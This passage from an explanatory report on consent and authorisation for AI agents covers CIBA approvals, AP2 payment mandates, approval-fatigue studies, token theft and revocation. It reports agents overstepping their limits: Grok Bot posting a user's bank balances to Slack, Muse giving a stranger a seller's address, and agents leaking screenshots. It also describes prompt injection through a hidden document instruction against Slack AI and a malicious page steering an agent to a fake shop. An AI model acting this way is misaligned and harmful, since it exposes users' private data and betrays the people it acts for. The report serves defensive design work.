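| Microsoft blueprint | The administrator who granted the permission and the developer who made it inheritable | The grants to the blueprint's principal and the blueprint's inheritable list |
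| Salesforce's approved users | The firm's Salesforce administrator | The profiles and permission sets linked to the application |
| ID-JAG | The identity provider's administrator and the operator of the destination | The identity provider's policy and the destination's trusted providers and access rules |

With pre-authorisation, someone still has to make the decision, but they make it earlier and in a different place. If one of the planning agents created in June edits Alice's calendar, it does so under the approval the administrator gave in March. By June, that administrator may have left the firm, and the reason for the approval may no longer apply. Microsoft advises firms to record why each permission is inheritable and who approved it. If the firm did that in March, Alice can at least find out whom to ask.

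## Can an agent ask while it works, or act within limits set beforehand?

When an administrator or developer pre-authorises an agent, Alice doesn't get to decide what it may do. She can keep that decision, even if the agent works while she sleeps, by having it send a request to her phone when it needs permission or by approving a set of limits before it starts.

Suppose Alice wants a pair of HX-20 headphones for no more than $200. At 6 p.m. she asks an agent to buy them with her own card from a shop called Harbour Audio if the price drops. At 2:10 a.m., while Alice is asleep, the shop cuts the price to $199.

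### Sending the request to the user's phone

An ordinary consent prompt appears in the user's browser, where the user may not see it. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) moves the prompt to another device, usually a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021) wrote *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* with people in mind rather than agents. Their examples include a bank teller who needs to confirm a customer's identity and a shopper who approves a payment at a till. Much like the teller's computer, an agent needs an answer from someone who isn't using its screen.

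The exchange has four steps:

1. The agent sends a request straight to the authorisation server. It proves its own identity, lists the scopes it needs and identifies Alice, for example by her email address.
2. The server replies at once with a request ID and the number of seconds until the request expires.
3. The server contacts Alice on her phone, where she signs in and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the agent receives an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

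The agent can learn the answer in three ways, and its developer chooses one when registering it:

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Poll | The agent checks with the server repeatedly, by default no more than once every five seconds |
| Ping | The server tells the agent that an answer is ready, and the agent collects the token |
| Push | The server sends the token directly to the agent |

If Alice answered at 7 a.m., an agent that had polled every five seconds since 2:10 would have checked 3,480 times. In ping mode, it would have needed one notification. But Ping Identity's PingOne service supports only polling, according to the company's *CIBA grant type*.

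Two of the standard's safeguards work less well for an agent than for a bank teller. One is the binding message, a short code that appears on both the phone and the screen where the request began. A customer at a bank counter can compare the two, but Alice has no second screen to check in the middle of the night. The other is a secret code that stops strangers from filling her phone with requests. She would have to give the program this code for every request, and the program must not store it, so an agent couldn't use it while she slept. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that programs with an existing secure connection to the user can usually do without the secret code, and Alice's agent would probably be one of them.

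### Naming an amount and a payee

Alice can't see what she is paying for from a scope such as "make payments". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let the agent describe a particular transaction instead. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, combines them with CIBA and gives the example "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp".

| | Broad scope | Rich Authorization Request |
|---|---|---|
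| What the agent requests | Permission to make payments | One payment of $199.00 to Harbour Audio |
| What Alice sees | "Allow this agent to make payments?" | "Approve payment of $199.00 to Harbour Audio?" |
| What her approval should allow | Any payment until the token expires | That payment only |

The payment service has to enforce those details. If it checked only that the token allowed payments, the agent could spend $900 after Alice had approved $199. Auth0 also makes the extension optional, so a developer who leaves it out may send Alice a generic prompt.

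A detailed approval request can accurately describe an action the user shouldn't approve. If a malicious web page steered the agent to a fake shop called Harbor Audio, Alice's phone would correctly show that name, and she would have to notice the missing letter to realise the shop was fake.

### An overnight purchase that needs approval

In Fernandez and colleagues' example, a request expires after 120 seconds. If the agent used that setting, Alice's request would lapse at 2:12 a.m., long before she woke up. The agent can ask for more time, though the server doesn't have to agree. With a six-hour limit, the night might go like this:

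1. At 2:10 a.m., the agent sees the new price and requests approval to pay Harbour Audio $199.
2. The server accepts the request and sends a notification to Alice's phone, which is on silent.
3. At 7 a.m., Alice reads the notification, signs in and approves the payment.
4. The agent collects its token and buys the headphones, if the offer is still open.

If the shop put the price back up to $230 at 6 a.m., Alice's approval came too late. Her $199 approval doesn't cover the higher price, so the agent would have to ask again. CIBA works well for purchases that can wait until morning, but a short overnight sale may end before the user sees the request.

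The server should also give the agent only the access this purchase needs. The standard's example response includes a refresh token, which is useful for a program that needs continuing access, but an agent buying one pair of headphones doesn't need one.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. That is a serious problem for an agent that needs hundreds of approvals a night, but not for one that needs just one.

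### Signing the limits first

If Alice doesn't want to miss the sale, she can approve the purchase before she goes to bed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets her do this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

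AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the agent gives it to the shop. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and with which card, and the agent gives it to the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment details.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's conditions for a future purchase, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. If Alice is present, she can approve the closed mandates herself. If she is going to be asleep, she approves open ones and the agent completes the purchase later:

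1. At 6 p.m., the agent drafts the open mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls instead of a language model.
2. Alice reads the conditions there and confirms them, for example with her fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates, which name the agent's cryptographic key so that a thief can't use a copy.
3. At 2:10 a.m., the agent puts the headphones in a shopping cart, and the shop signs the cart's contents.
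4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with Alice's conditions. If it complies, the provider issues a token for the payment.
6. The shop compares the cart with her conditions and takes the payment.

In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate on the user's behalf, and the shop has to trust that the company got her approval.

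### One mandate and four possible purchases

Alice's conditions are:

- **Item:** one pair of HX-20 headphones
- **Shop:** Harbour Audio
- **Price:** no more than $200
- **Expiry:** 8 a.m.

The prices match those in AP2's sample, where an agent with a $200 limit spends $199 on a pair of shoes. The mandates in that sample last one hour. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish, which for Alice's purchase means the whole night.

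| What the agent tries to buy | Result |
|---|---|
| HX-20 for $199 at 2:10 a.m. | The purchase goes through |
| HX-20 for $215, including delivery, at 2:10 a.m. | The credential provider refuses because the price is too high |
| HX-30 for $180 at 2:10 a.m. | The shop refuses because it is the wrong item |
| HX-20 for $195 at 9 a.m. | The purchase fails because the mandates have expired |

The agent's language model can't override these refusals, because ordinary code at the shop and the credential provider makes the checks. AP2 assumes that prompt injection can't be reliably prevented, and it treats every language model as a possible attacker. A malicious web page might still cause the agent to pay $200 when another permitted shop charges $150, but the credential provider would refuse a $900 payment.

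The protection against buying the same thing twice is weaker. The $200 limit applies to each purchase, so a manipulated agent could try to use the mandates again. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. That rule depends partly on the agent, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. Payment companies may reject a second purchase, but the specification doesn't require them to. If none did, Alice could be charged $398 for two pairs of headphones.

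If the shop isn't sure that a product meets the conditions in Alice's mandate, it can require her to confirm the purchase herself. According to the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform the agent uses support them.

### Limits on budgets, targets and numbers of actions

For repeated purchases, AP2 lets a user limit how often the agent can pay, how many payments it can make and how much it can spend in total. Suppose Alice lets an agent buy printer ink once a month for a year, for up to $40 each time and $300 overall. At $40 per order, the agent can place seven orders, for $280. An eighth would take the total to $320, so the payment company should refuse it even though Alice allowed 12 orders. The company has to keep a running total to enforce the overall limit.

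Developers also have to be careful with units. AP2 defines the limit for a single payment in cents, so $200 is 20000. It doesn't specify a unit for the total budget, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A developer who entered 20000 there, meaning $200, might give the agent a budget of $20,000. The documentation is inconsistent even about single payments, because one example has a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents.

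Similar limits would be useful for other tasks. Alice might let an agent move up to ten of her meetings a day, but only meetings with colleagues. An ordinary scope such as "edit calendar" can't express either condition. The firm would need a program between the agent and the calendar service that checked who was attending each meeting, counted the day's changes and blocked any change that broke either limit.

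Users may not have to write such rules from scratch. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that reuses an earlier approval only for the same tool and within set boundaries. If Alice lets the agent move one meeting with Ben, it might be able to move another without asking, but it would have to ask before moving a meeting with a client.

### Turning an instruction into rules

One of AP2's example instructions is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the maximum price are easy to enforce because they can go straight into the mandates. "Close to the main stage" is much harder. AP2's existing rules check an item against a list, so someone would have to decide which seats are close enough and list them all. Developers can add new types of rule, but each needs an exact test that a computer can apply.

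The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The agent must repeat its understanding of the purchase to the user for approval, which gives Alice a chance to correct a mistake but also makes her responsible for spotting it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested another way to connect plain language with enforceable rules. Users could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences they understood, such as deleting something or spending money. A language model then read the description of each of the agent's tools and decided which of these consequences the tool could have.

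The model correctly identified the main action for 90 of 100 tools it hadn't seen before, but this wasn't accurate enough to protect users. When Yan simulated "never" rules, 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped got through. Asking the user about low-confidence cases reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, its choice of actions varied for five of them.

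The model classified what a tool could do in general, not what the agent was about to do with it. Even if every tool were classified perfectly, the same rule would apply whether the agent emailed a lunch invitation to Ben or the firm's accounts to a journalist.

Choosing sensible rules on users' behalf is also hard. In Wu and colleagues' *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people decided which data a future AI assistant could share with various apps. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the 203 American participants often disagreed with one another. The same person might also share their location with one app but not another. A default rule about location would therefore be wrong for many people and sometimes wrong for most of the rest.

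### Do people read what they approve?

Alice's approval protects her only if she pays attention, whether she gives it on her phone in the morning or on a trusted surface the evening before. Earlier studies found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Studies of security warnings found that people paid less attention as they saw more of them.

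The same thing seems to happen with agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which until recently asked by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The article's experiment is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was about permission prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

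Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own projects. But these limitations probably don't fully explain why more than 85% of people approved a clearly dangerous command.

Yan studied people who didn't work in software. The 113 American participants supervised a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of controlling it:

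| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The user sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who set rules in advance got the least protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved most of what the agent asked to do. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Some approved actions that they had said before the experiment the agent should never take.

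The experiment shows that people may not use the chance to set firm limits, even when an interface offers it. It doesn't prove that writing rules makes people less careful. The group that wrote rules saw prompts only for actions that those rules sent back to them, and Yan recruited more people for this group after the original random assignment. The result was similar without the extra participants, but the difference between this group and the one with model review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules were also very broad, so "ask" may have been a reasonable choice for people who didn't know what the agent would do.

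When they had to approve every action, Yan's participants blocked 60% of fairly mild unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. One likely reason for the gap is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and had good reason to refuse seven of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many technical ones. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but they suggest that prompts work better when they are few and easy to understand.

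There is less evidence on how well people understand what they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants could generally follow what they could see, such as an agent's output and the changes it made, but were less sure how it made decisions or used data. How closely they checked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. These are participants' own accounts, which may make their behaviour sound better than it was. Yan's participants reported a high level of control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

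### What would 200 prompts a day cost?

Anthropic describes developers as making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. If Alice got 200 prompts a day and spent ten seconds on each, they would take her about 33 minutes. Over 220 working days, that comes to 122 hours, or roughly 15 eight-hour days. If all 400 employees did the same, the firm would spend about 222 hours a day on prompts, the work of about 28 full-time staff.

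Ten seconds is realistic, since Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt when they had to approve everything. The ten seconds don't include the time Alice would need to get back to what she was doing.

All that time might not buy much safety. Suppose one of the 200 prompts is dangerous and could come at any point in the day. If Alice caught 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, as the rates in Anthropic's test roughly suggest, her chance of catching it would be:

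*(50 ÷ 200) × 17% + (150 ÷ 200) × 5% = 8%*

This estimate is rough, because breaks might restore her attention and some dangers are easier to spot than others. But if a firm relied on Alice to catch the problem, she would probably miss it.

South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread, which would make careful review impossible. Limits set beforehand can reduce the number. If rules dealt with 195 of Alice's 200 prompts, she could spend a full minute on each of the remaining five. She could then combine the two routes, with signed limits covering routine purchases and the agent sending a request to her phone for an unusual one.

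It is less clear how a system should decide which prompts to remove. Yan suggests looking for patterns in a user's decisions and proposing a narrower rule. For example, if Alice keeps approving messages to Ben, the system could offer to allow all messages to him. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may just be tired. Yan's proposal asks the user to confirm the new rule, which helps, but someone who has stopped reading prompts may not read that one either.

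Anthropic's solution is to have an automated check make most of the decisions. Since August, this has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but allowed 116 of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Under this arrangement, Alice would be consenting to let Anthropic's software judge which actions are safe, instead of approving each action or setting exact limits herself.

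An agent could also ask about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may think harder about plans, but they could also be rejecting them to get better code rather than because they see a danger.

### Can Alice approve access to other people's data?

Neither route gives Alice more authority than she already has. Under the overlap rule, she can't let the agent into Ben's mailbox by tapping "approve", and she can't raise the $1,000 limit on her company card by signing a mandate for $5,000.

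The agent could use CIBA to ask Ben instead. The request would go to his phone, where he could approve access to his own mailbox if the firm allowed it. This might work for a task involving five colleagues, though the agent would have to wait for all five to answer. Job C would still need an administrator if the plan had to include everyone's calendar.

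## How does each kind of consent go wrong, and who can take it back?

A valid grant can still lead to harm, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Someone may give an agent access it shouldn't have, or more than the job needs. A thief may steal the tokens issued under a sensible grant. An agent may have the right permissions and misuse them. Strictly speaking, only a mistaken or excessive grant is a failure of consent, but a broader grant lets a thief or a misbehaving agent do more damage.

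### Fraudulent programs with genuine prompts

A fraudster can try to get into Alice's mail without her password by registering a program under a believable name and sending her a link. The link opens her usual, genuine sign-in page, followed by a prompt to grant real permissions. If she approves, the authorisation server stores a grant and issues tokens, as it would for any other program. A second sign-in check on her phone doesn't protect her, because she is the person signing in.

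In May 2017, a fraud of this kind spread through Gmail. People received an email that appeared to share a document, with a link to Google's real consent page. The page showed a request for access to their mail and contacts from a program falsely named "Google Docs". If they agreed, the program sent the same email to their contacts. Google stopped the attack in about an hour and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could have been around a million people.

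The same trick would work well with AI agents, although the program in that case was not one. Google Docs had no obvious reason to request permission to send mail, so a careful user might have become suspicious. But a real mail assistant needs to read Alice's inbox, send replies and keep working while she is away, so a fake one could ask for the same permissions.

The name on the prompt may not help Alice either. South describes how MCP relied on a system that let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. This made new connections easy, but it also created large numbers of anonymous clients. A firm's limits on user consent can keep Alice from approving an unknown program, but they don't help her judge the programs she can still approve.

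### One login for every Bot

A user can also give a genuine agent too many connections. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's AI company, exposed the finances of one of its users, the technology founder and investor Shane Mac. Around the start of October, the agent posted his personal bank balances to an executive channel on his company's Slack. The post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared under Mac's own name and itemised his spending on a home gym. When he complained, the agent apologised and went to delete the message if it was still there.

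Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. This is the product's normal setup. According to xAI's documentation, each user gets one computer for all their Bots, and every Bot can use that computer's files, browser sessions and stored credentials. This lets Bots hand work to one another, but xAI warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary.

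Suppose Alice signs one Bot in to her bank to manage her household budget and another in to Slack to help her team. On the shared computer, either Bot could read her balance and post it in Slack, which neither could do on separate computers. If she had three Bots and signed each in to two services of its own, each Bot could use all six services on a shared computer. That makes 18 pairings of a Bot with a service, compared with six on separate computers.

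Some prompts are just as broad. When a Bot first asks to run a command on the user's own computer, the prompt covers all of that user's Bots, and choosing "Always allow" changes the setting for them all. A team's administrator can disable that option. xAI recommends a separate user account for work that needs its own computer and credentials.

### What 700 companies' connections exposed

With administrator consent, one grant can cover a whole organisation's data. Many companies put Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites. Drift could connect to a company's customer database in Salesforce, and an administrator would normally approve such a connection. The theft of tokens from Drift shows how much a thief can gain from these connections.

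McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to its clients, covers the original break-in. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that the theft affected, supply most of the later dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's development platform |
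| 8 to 18 August, at least | Thieves use Drift's tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft announces a security issue and asks customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Cloudflare learns that the breach affects it |
| 26 August | Google warns that thieves have used the stolen tokens to take large amounts of data |

Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Each had decided separately to connect Drift, but Salesloft held the tokens for all of them, so the thieves who broke into Salesloft could reach hundreds of companies.

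The stolen tokens were genuine, so Salesforce would have treated the thieves' requests as Drift's. The thieves didn't have to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. Some of the tokens were refresh tokens, so the short life of an access token offered little protection.

The thieves got into the Salesforce system that Cloudflare used for customer support. Most of the data was contact details and basic support cases, but customers sometimes paste passwords or tokens into support requests. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift* reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. The company found no compromise of its services or infrastructure. It accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and apologised to customers.

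Thieves took similar secrets elsewhere, including passwords and credentials for two cloud services, AWS and Snowflake (Çelebi, 2025, *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations*). A grant that only allowed Drift to read records could therefore give a thief access to systems unconnected to Drift. An administrator can reduce this risk by limiting which records an agent can read. A chat agent that handles website enquiries may not need years of old support cases.

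### Approvals that nobody remembers

Failures of pre-authorisation tend to be harder to notice. The administrator who approved a template may have left the firm, and an agent's own record may not list the permissions it inherited. None of the incidents described here clearly involves an agent misusing a forgotten pre-authorisation, perhaps partly because access that nobody can see is hard to identify as the cause.

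A pre-authorisation usually attaches to an agent's ID, but the software behind that ID can change. Suppose the developers of the firm's finance system add an invoice agent to their trusted list in January. In April, the supplier gives the agent a new language model and a tool for sending email. In July, another company buys the supplier. If the ID stays the same, the agent keeps its access to invoices, even though nobody at the firm decided to trust the July version.

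Grok Bot's shared computer can have a similar effect without anyone arranging it. If Alice signs in to her bank for one Bot and creates another a month later, the second Bot starts with access to her bank account, so she has in effect pre-authorised it by signing in for the first.

Users may find out about such access only when an agent does something unexpected. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that Muse, Meta's AI agent, surprised a Meta employee by sending a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message while it travels between phones, but it doesn't hide the message from software that can read the screen or notifications. If the employee had never approved that kind of access, the agent didn't have her consent. Even if she had approved it and forgotten, her consent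 might have been valid but of little use to her.

Regularly reviewing old approvals can help. A firm might remove any permission that an agent hasn't used for 90 days, but it would have to make exceptions. For example, an agent that prepares annual tax forms may need its main permission only once a year.

### When the permission was right and the agent was wrong

Hostile text can make an agent use a valid permission against the person who granted it. In 2024, the security company PromptArmor found that instructions hidden in a document could mislead Slack's AI assistant (TechRadar, *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more*). Salesforce, which owns Slack, acknowledged that an attacker in the same workspace could have used the flaw to trick users into giving up certain data. It fixed the flaw and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

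The assistant had to read messages and files to do its job, so a careful user could have approved that access. A more detailed consent prompt wouldn't have helped, because the danger came from a document the assistant read later.

Agents can also misuse permissions when nobody attacks them. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse gave a man's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged a pickup without telling him. If he had let the agent answer buyers, its permission to send messages was probably valid. An ordinary scope for sending messages doesn't distinguish a reply about the price from one that contains an address.

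The same problem can occur on a much larger scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* that the organisations affected by one leak included Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI developer. Permission to take a screenshot and permission to upload a file can each be reasonable, but an agent with both can publish confidential information.

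One way to tell a failure of consent from a failure of behaviour is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had done exactly what its user wanted. The Drift thieves would still have had the tokens, so that was a failure of consent. Muse would have asked the seller before giving out his address, so that was a failure of behaviour. Mac's case involved both. His agent posted private information in the wrong place, but it could do so only because it had access to both his finances and his company's Slack.

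The distinction affects the remedy. Withdrawing Muse's permission to send messages would protect the seller's address, but it would also stop the agent from answering buyers. Requiring his approval before the agent shared an address would protect it while letting the agent keep answering buyers. For Drift, withdrawing the permission was urgent because the thieves were using it directly.

### Who can withdraw a grant?

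The person who gave a permission can usually withdraw it, but another grant may leave the agent with the same access. In the systems described so far, the main possibilities are:

| Kind of grant | Who can withdraw it | What may still give the agent access |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own consent | Alice or an administrator | An administrator's grant for all users |
| Delegated access for all users | An administrator | Consents that individual users gave earlier |
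| App-only access | An administrator | A separate role, or a grant for one mailbox or folder |
| Resource owner's trusted list | The owner or developers of the resource | Consents already on record |
| Permission inherited from a blueprint | An administrator, or the developer who made it inheritable | A permission granted directly to the agent |
| Access through an identity provider (ID-JAG) | The identity provider's administrator or the operator of the destination | A personal connection that the user set up |

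Suppose Alice withdraws her consent for an agent to edit her calendar, but an administrator has approved the same scope for all 400 employees. The agent can still edit her calendar. She would have to ask the administrator to exclude her. In Microsoft's system, the administrator would do this by changing who may use the agent, because a tenant-wide grant has no exception for one person.

According to Asböck's account of Microsoft's September change, AI Administrators can approve delegated permissions but can't revoke them. A firm that gives staff this role should also have someone available at night and at weekends who can revoke an agent's permissions.

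Suppliers and platforms can also withdraw access. Çelebi reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access themselves, and that Drift disappeared from Salesforce's app marketplace. This protected customers who hadn't yet responded, but it also cut off companies that would have preferred to keep the service running. The interruption was probably worth it because thieves were already using the tokens.

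Salesloft had asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce so that their old tokens would stop working. Its notice of 20 August didn't mention that anyone had stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security points out, so customers had little reason to treat the request as urgent. Reconnecting also replaces the tokens without withdrawing consent. The supplier keeps the same access, so reconnecting doesn't help if intruders are still inside the supplier's systems and can steal the new tokens.

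Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google's researchers found further attacks and told customers to treat the tokens for Drift's integrations beyond Salesforce as compromised too. A firm that had replaced only its Salesforce token could have left an email connection open.

### What survives a new password or a departure?

Alice may first respond to a suspicious agent by changing her password. This stops a program that signs in with the old password, but it doesn't necessarily cancel OAuth tokens.

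Services differ on whether changing a password ends an agent's access. Google cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail access when the user changes their password. Microsoft generally keeps refresh tokens valid for programs that run on a server and have their own credentials, as many agents do. Alice should therefore remove the agent's grant as well as change her password.

Agents that use a browser can be particularly hard to cut off. South warns that screen-controlling agents bypass the controls built into ordinary connections between programs. A bank, for example, may have a record only of what appears to be a customer signing in, with no record of an agent and no grant to revoke. To withdraw Grok Bot's access to such a service, the user has to sign out of it on the shared computer. Closing the laptop has no effect, because the Bots run elsewhere and xAI designed them to keep working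 in the background.

If Alice leaves the firm, an administrator normally disables her account. The authorisation server should then refuse to renew any token that depends on that account, so job B, which sorts her mail overnight, will stop. Job C, which reads all 400 calendars, will keep running if it has app-only access. An agent with its own user account will also keep running, even if Alice was the only person who knew what the agent did.

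Outside services must also be notified that Alice has left. South recommends the methods firms use for employees' accounts, including SCIM, a standard that lets an identity provider automatically create, update and remove accounts in other services. Without it, an administrator might disable Alice's main account but forget her account at a project tracker, where an agent still has a refresh token.

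### What happens after someone withdraws access at 2 p.m.?

Even when an administrator withdraws the correct grant, an access token may still work until it expires, depending on how the resource server checks tokens.

Many access tokens contain everything the resource server needs to check them by itself, including the scopes, the expiry time and a signature from the authorisation server. This is fast, but the resource server may keep accepting a token after somebody has withdrawn the grant. If it instead checks with the authorisation server before each request, a withdrawal takes effect at once, but every request is slower and the service depends on the authorisation server. Some services compromise by checking tokens themselves and receiving notices of urgent changes, such as a disabled account.

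Workday's published token lifetimes illustrate how long withdrawing consent could take. When one of Workday's own agents acts for a user, its access token can last up to 60 minutes. A token for an outside company's agent lasts four hours, and customers currently can't shorten it.

Suppose one agent of each kind receives a token at 1:45 p.m., and an administrator withdraws both agents' access at 2 p.m. Assume that neither agent can get another token, but that nothing cancels the tokens they already have:

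| Time | Workday's own agent | Outside company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1:45 p.m. | Receives a 60-minute token | Receives a four-hour token |
| 2:00 p.m. | Administrator withdraws access, but the token still works | Administrator withdraws access, but the token still works |
| 2:45 p.m. | Token expires | Token still works |
| 5:45 p.m. | No access | Token expires |

The outside agent keeps access for three hours and 45 minutes after the withdrawal. If it sends one request every two seconds, it can make 6,750 more requests, compared with 1,350 for Workday's agent. If withdrawals came at random points in a token's life, the average delay would be 30 minutes for Workday's own agents and two hours for outside agents.

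These are upper limits, because Workday's guide doesn't specify whether deactivating an agent cancels its current tokens. In delegate mode, an administrator may also have a quicker option, since removing Alice from the group allowed to use a skill should block the agent even while its token is valid. Taking away her right to the data should block it too, but would also stop her from doing the work herself.

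Short token lifetimes help most when a thief has only an access token. In the Drift case, the data theft began at least 12 days before Salesloft's announcement, and the thieves had refresh tokens. Cutting each access token's life from four hours to one would have made little difference until someone noticed the theft and cancelled the refresh tokens.

### Withdrawing access along a chain of agents

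The delay can grow when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a planning agent receives a 60-minute token at 1:45 p.m. At 2:40, it exchanges that token for a new one for a booking agent. At 3:35, the booking agent does the same for a payment agent. If each new token also lasts 60 minutes, the payment agent's token expires at 4:35, nearly two hours after the first token expired.

Suppose an administrator withdraws the planning agent's access at 2 p.m. If the authorisation server checks only that the planning agent's token is genuine and hasn't expired, it may still allow the exchange at 2:40. The chain could then continue for more than two and a half hours after the withdrawal.

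Two rules would prevent this. The authorisation server could check the original grant before every exchange, and would then refuse the one at 2:40. It could also forbid any new token from outlasting the one the agent exchanged for it, so every token in the chain would expire by 2:45. The second rule is useful if a notice of the withdrawal gets lost, but it would interrupt legitimate tasks that take longer than an hour.

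These rules are harder to apply when several companies run the services. The booking agent may use an authorisation server that never receives notice of the withdrawal. South also warns that chains of agents lack clear ways to narrow permissions at each step. A planning agent that can edit calendars and make payments should give the booking agent only the calendar permission, but a poorly designed chain might pass on both.

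An agent can obtain new credentials while it works. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) imagine an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on a single cloud computer with permission only to read data. The agent pays correctly and the provider delivers the computer, but it comes with an administrator's credential. That credential may still work even if the agent gets a refund or someone revokes the permission that let it buy the computer.

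Zhu and Wang propose putting a separate program between the agent and whatever it acquires:

1. The program receives the new account or credential and keeps it in quarantine.
2. It checks with the provider what the credential can actually do.
3. It allows the agent to use the credential only if this fits the limits for the whole task.
4. It checks again before each protected action, so a later withdrawal blocks the next action.

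The agent receives a reference that works only through the program, not the credential itself. In tests on prepared sequences of events, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Those results are encouraging, but the design depends on every purchase and protected action going through the program. If an agent can open an account through an ordinary web browser, the program may have no record of that account.

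### Turning off the agent itself

If a firm isn't sure which grants an agent has, it can disable the agent's identity. The agent then can't prove who it is to the authorisation server, so it can't get new tokens under any grant that depends on that identity. This is quicker than finding every permission, but it stops the agent for everyone who uses it.

The firm still has to find all the agent's accounts. A Workday agent that works in both modes, for example, needs two. Activating the agent automatically turns on its accounts. An administrator who deactivates it in an emergency should confirm that both are off, particularly if a background task is causing the problem.

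Bot accounts on the social network X have a simpler arrangement. According to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*, a bot account has no password or ordinary login, and a program can act as the bot only by presenting the bot's token. The project that owns the bot can revoke or replace the token, which should shut out a thief without affecting anyone's personal account.

Disabling an agent's identity is usually a better first step than deleting it, because investigators may need the record to find out what the agent did and who approved it. The firm can also turn the agent back on if the alarm proves false. Neither step takes back data the agent has already copied or tokens it has passed to others.

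### Who acted, and who is responsible?

Somebody has to decide to turn the agent off. Its owner usually knows how it works and how to stop it, while its sponsor should know why the firm needs it and what will happen if it stops. If the agent runs payroll, the sponsor might prevent a panicked administrator from shutting it down and leaving 400 people unpaid.

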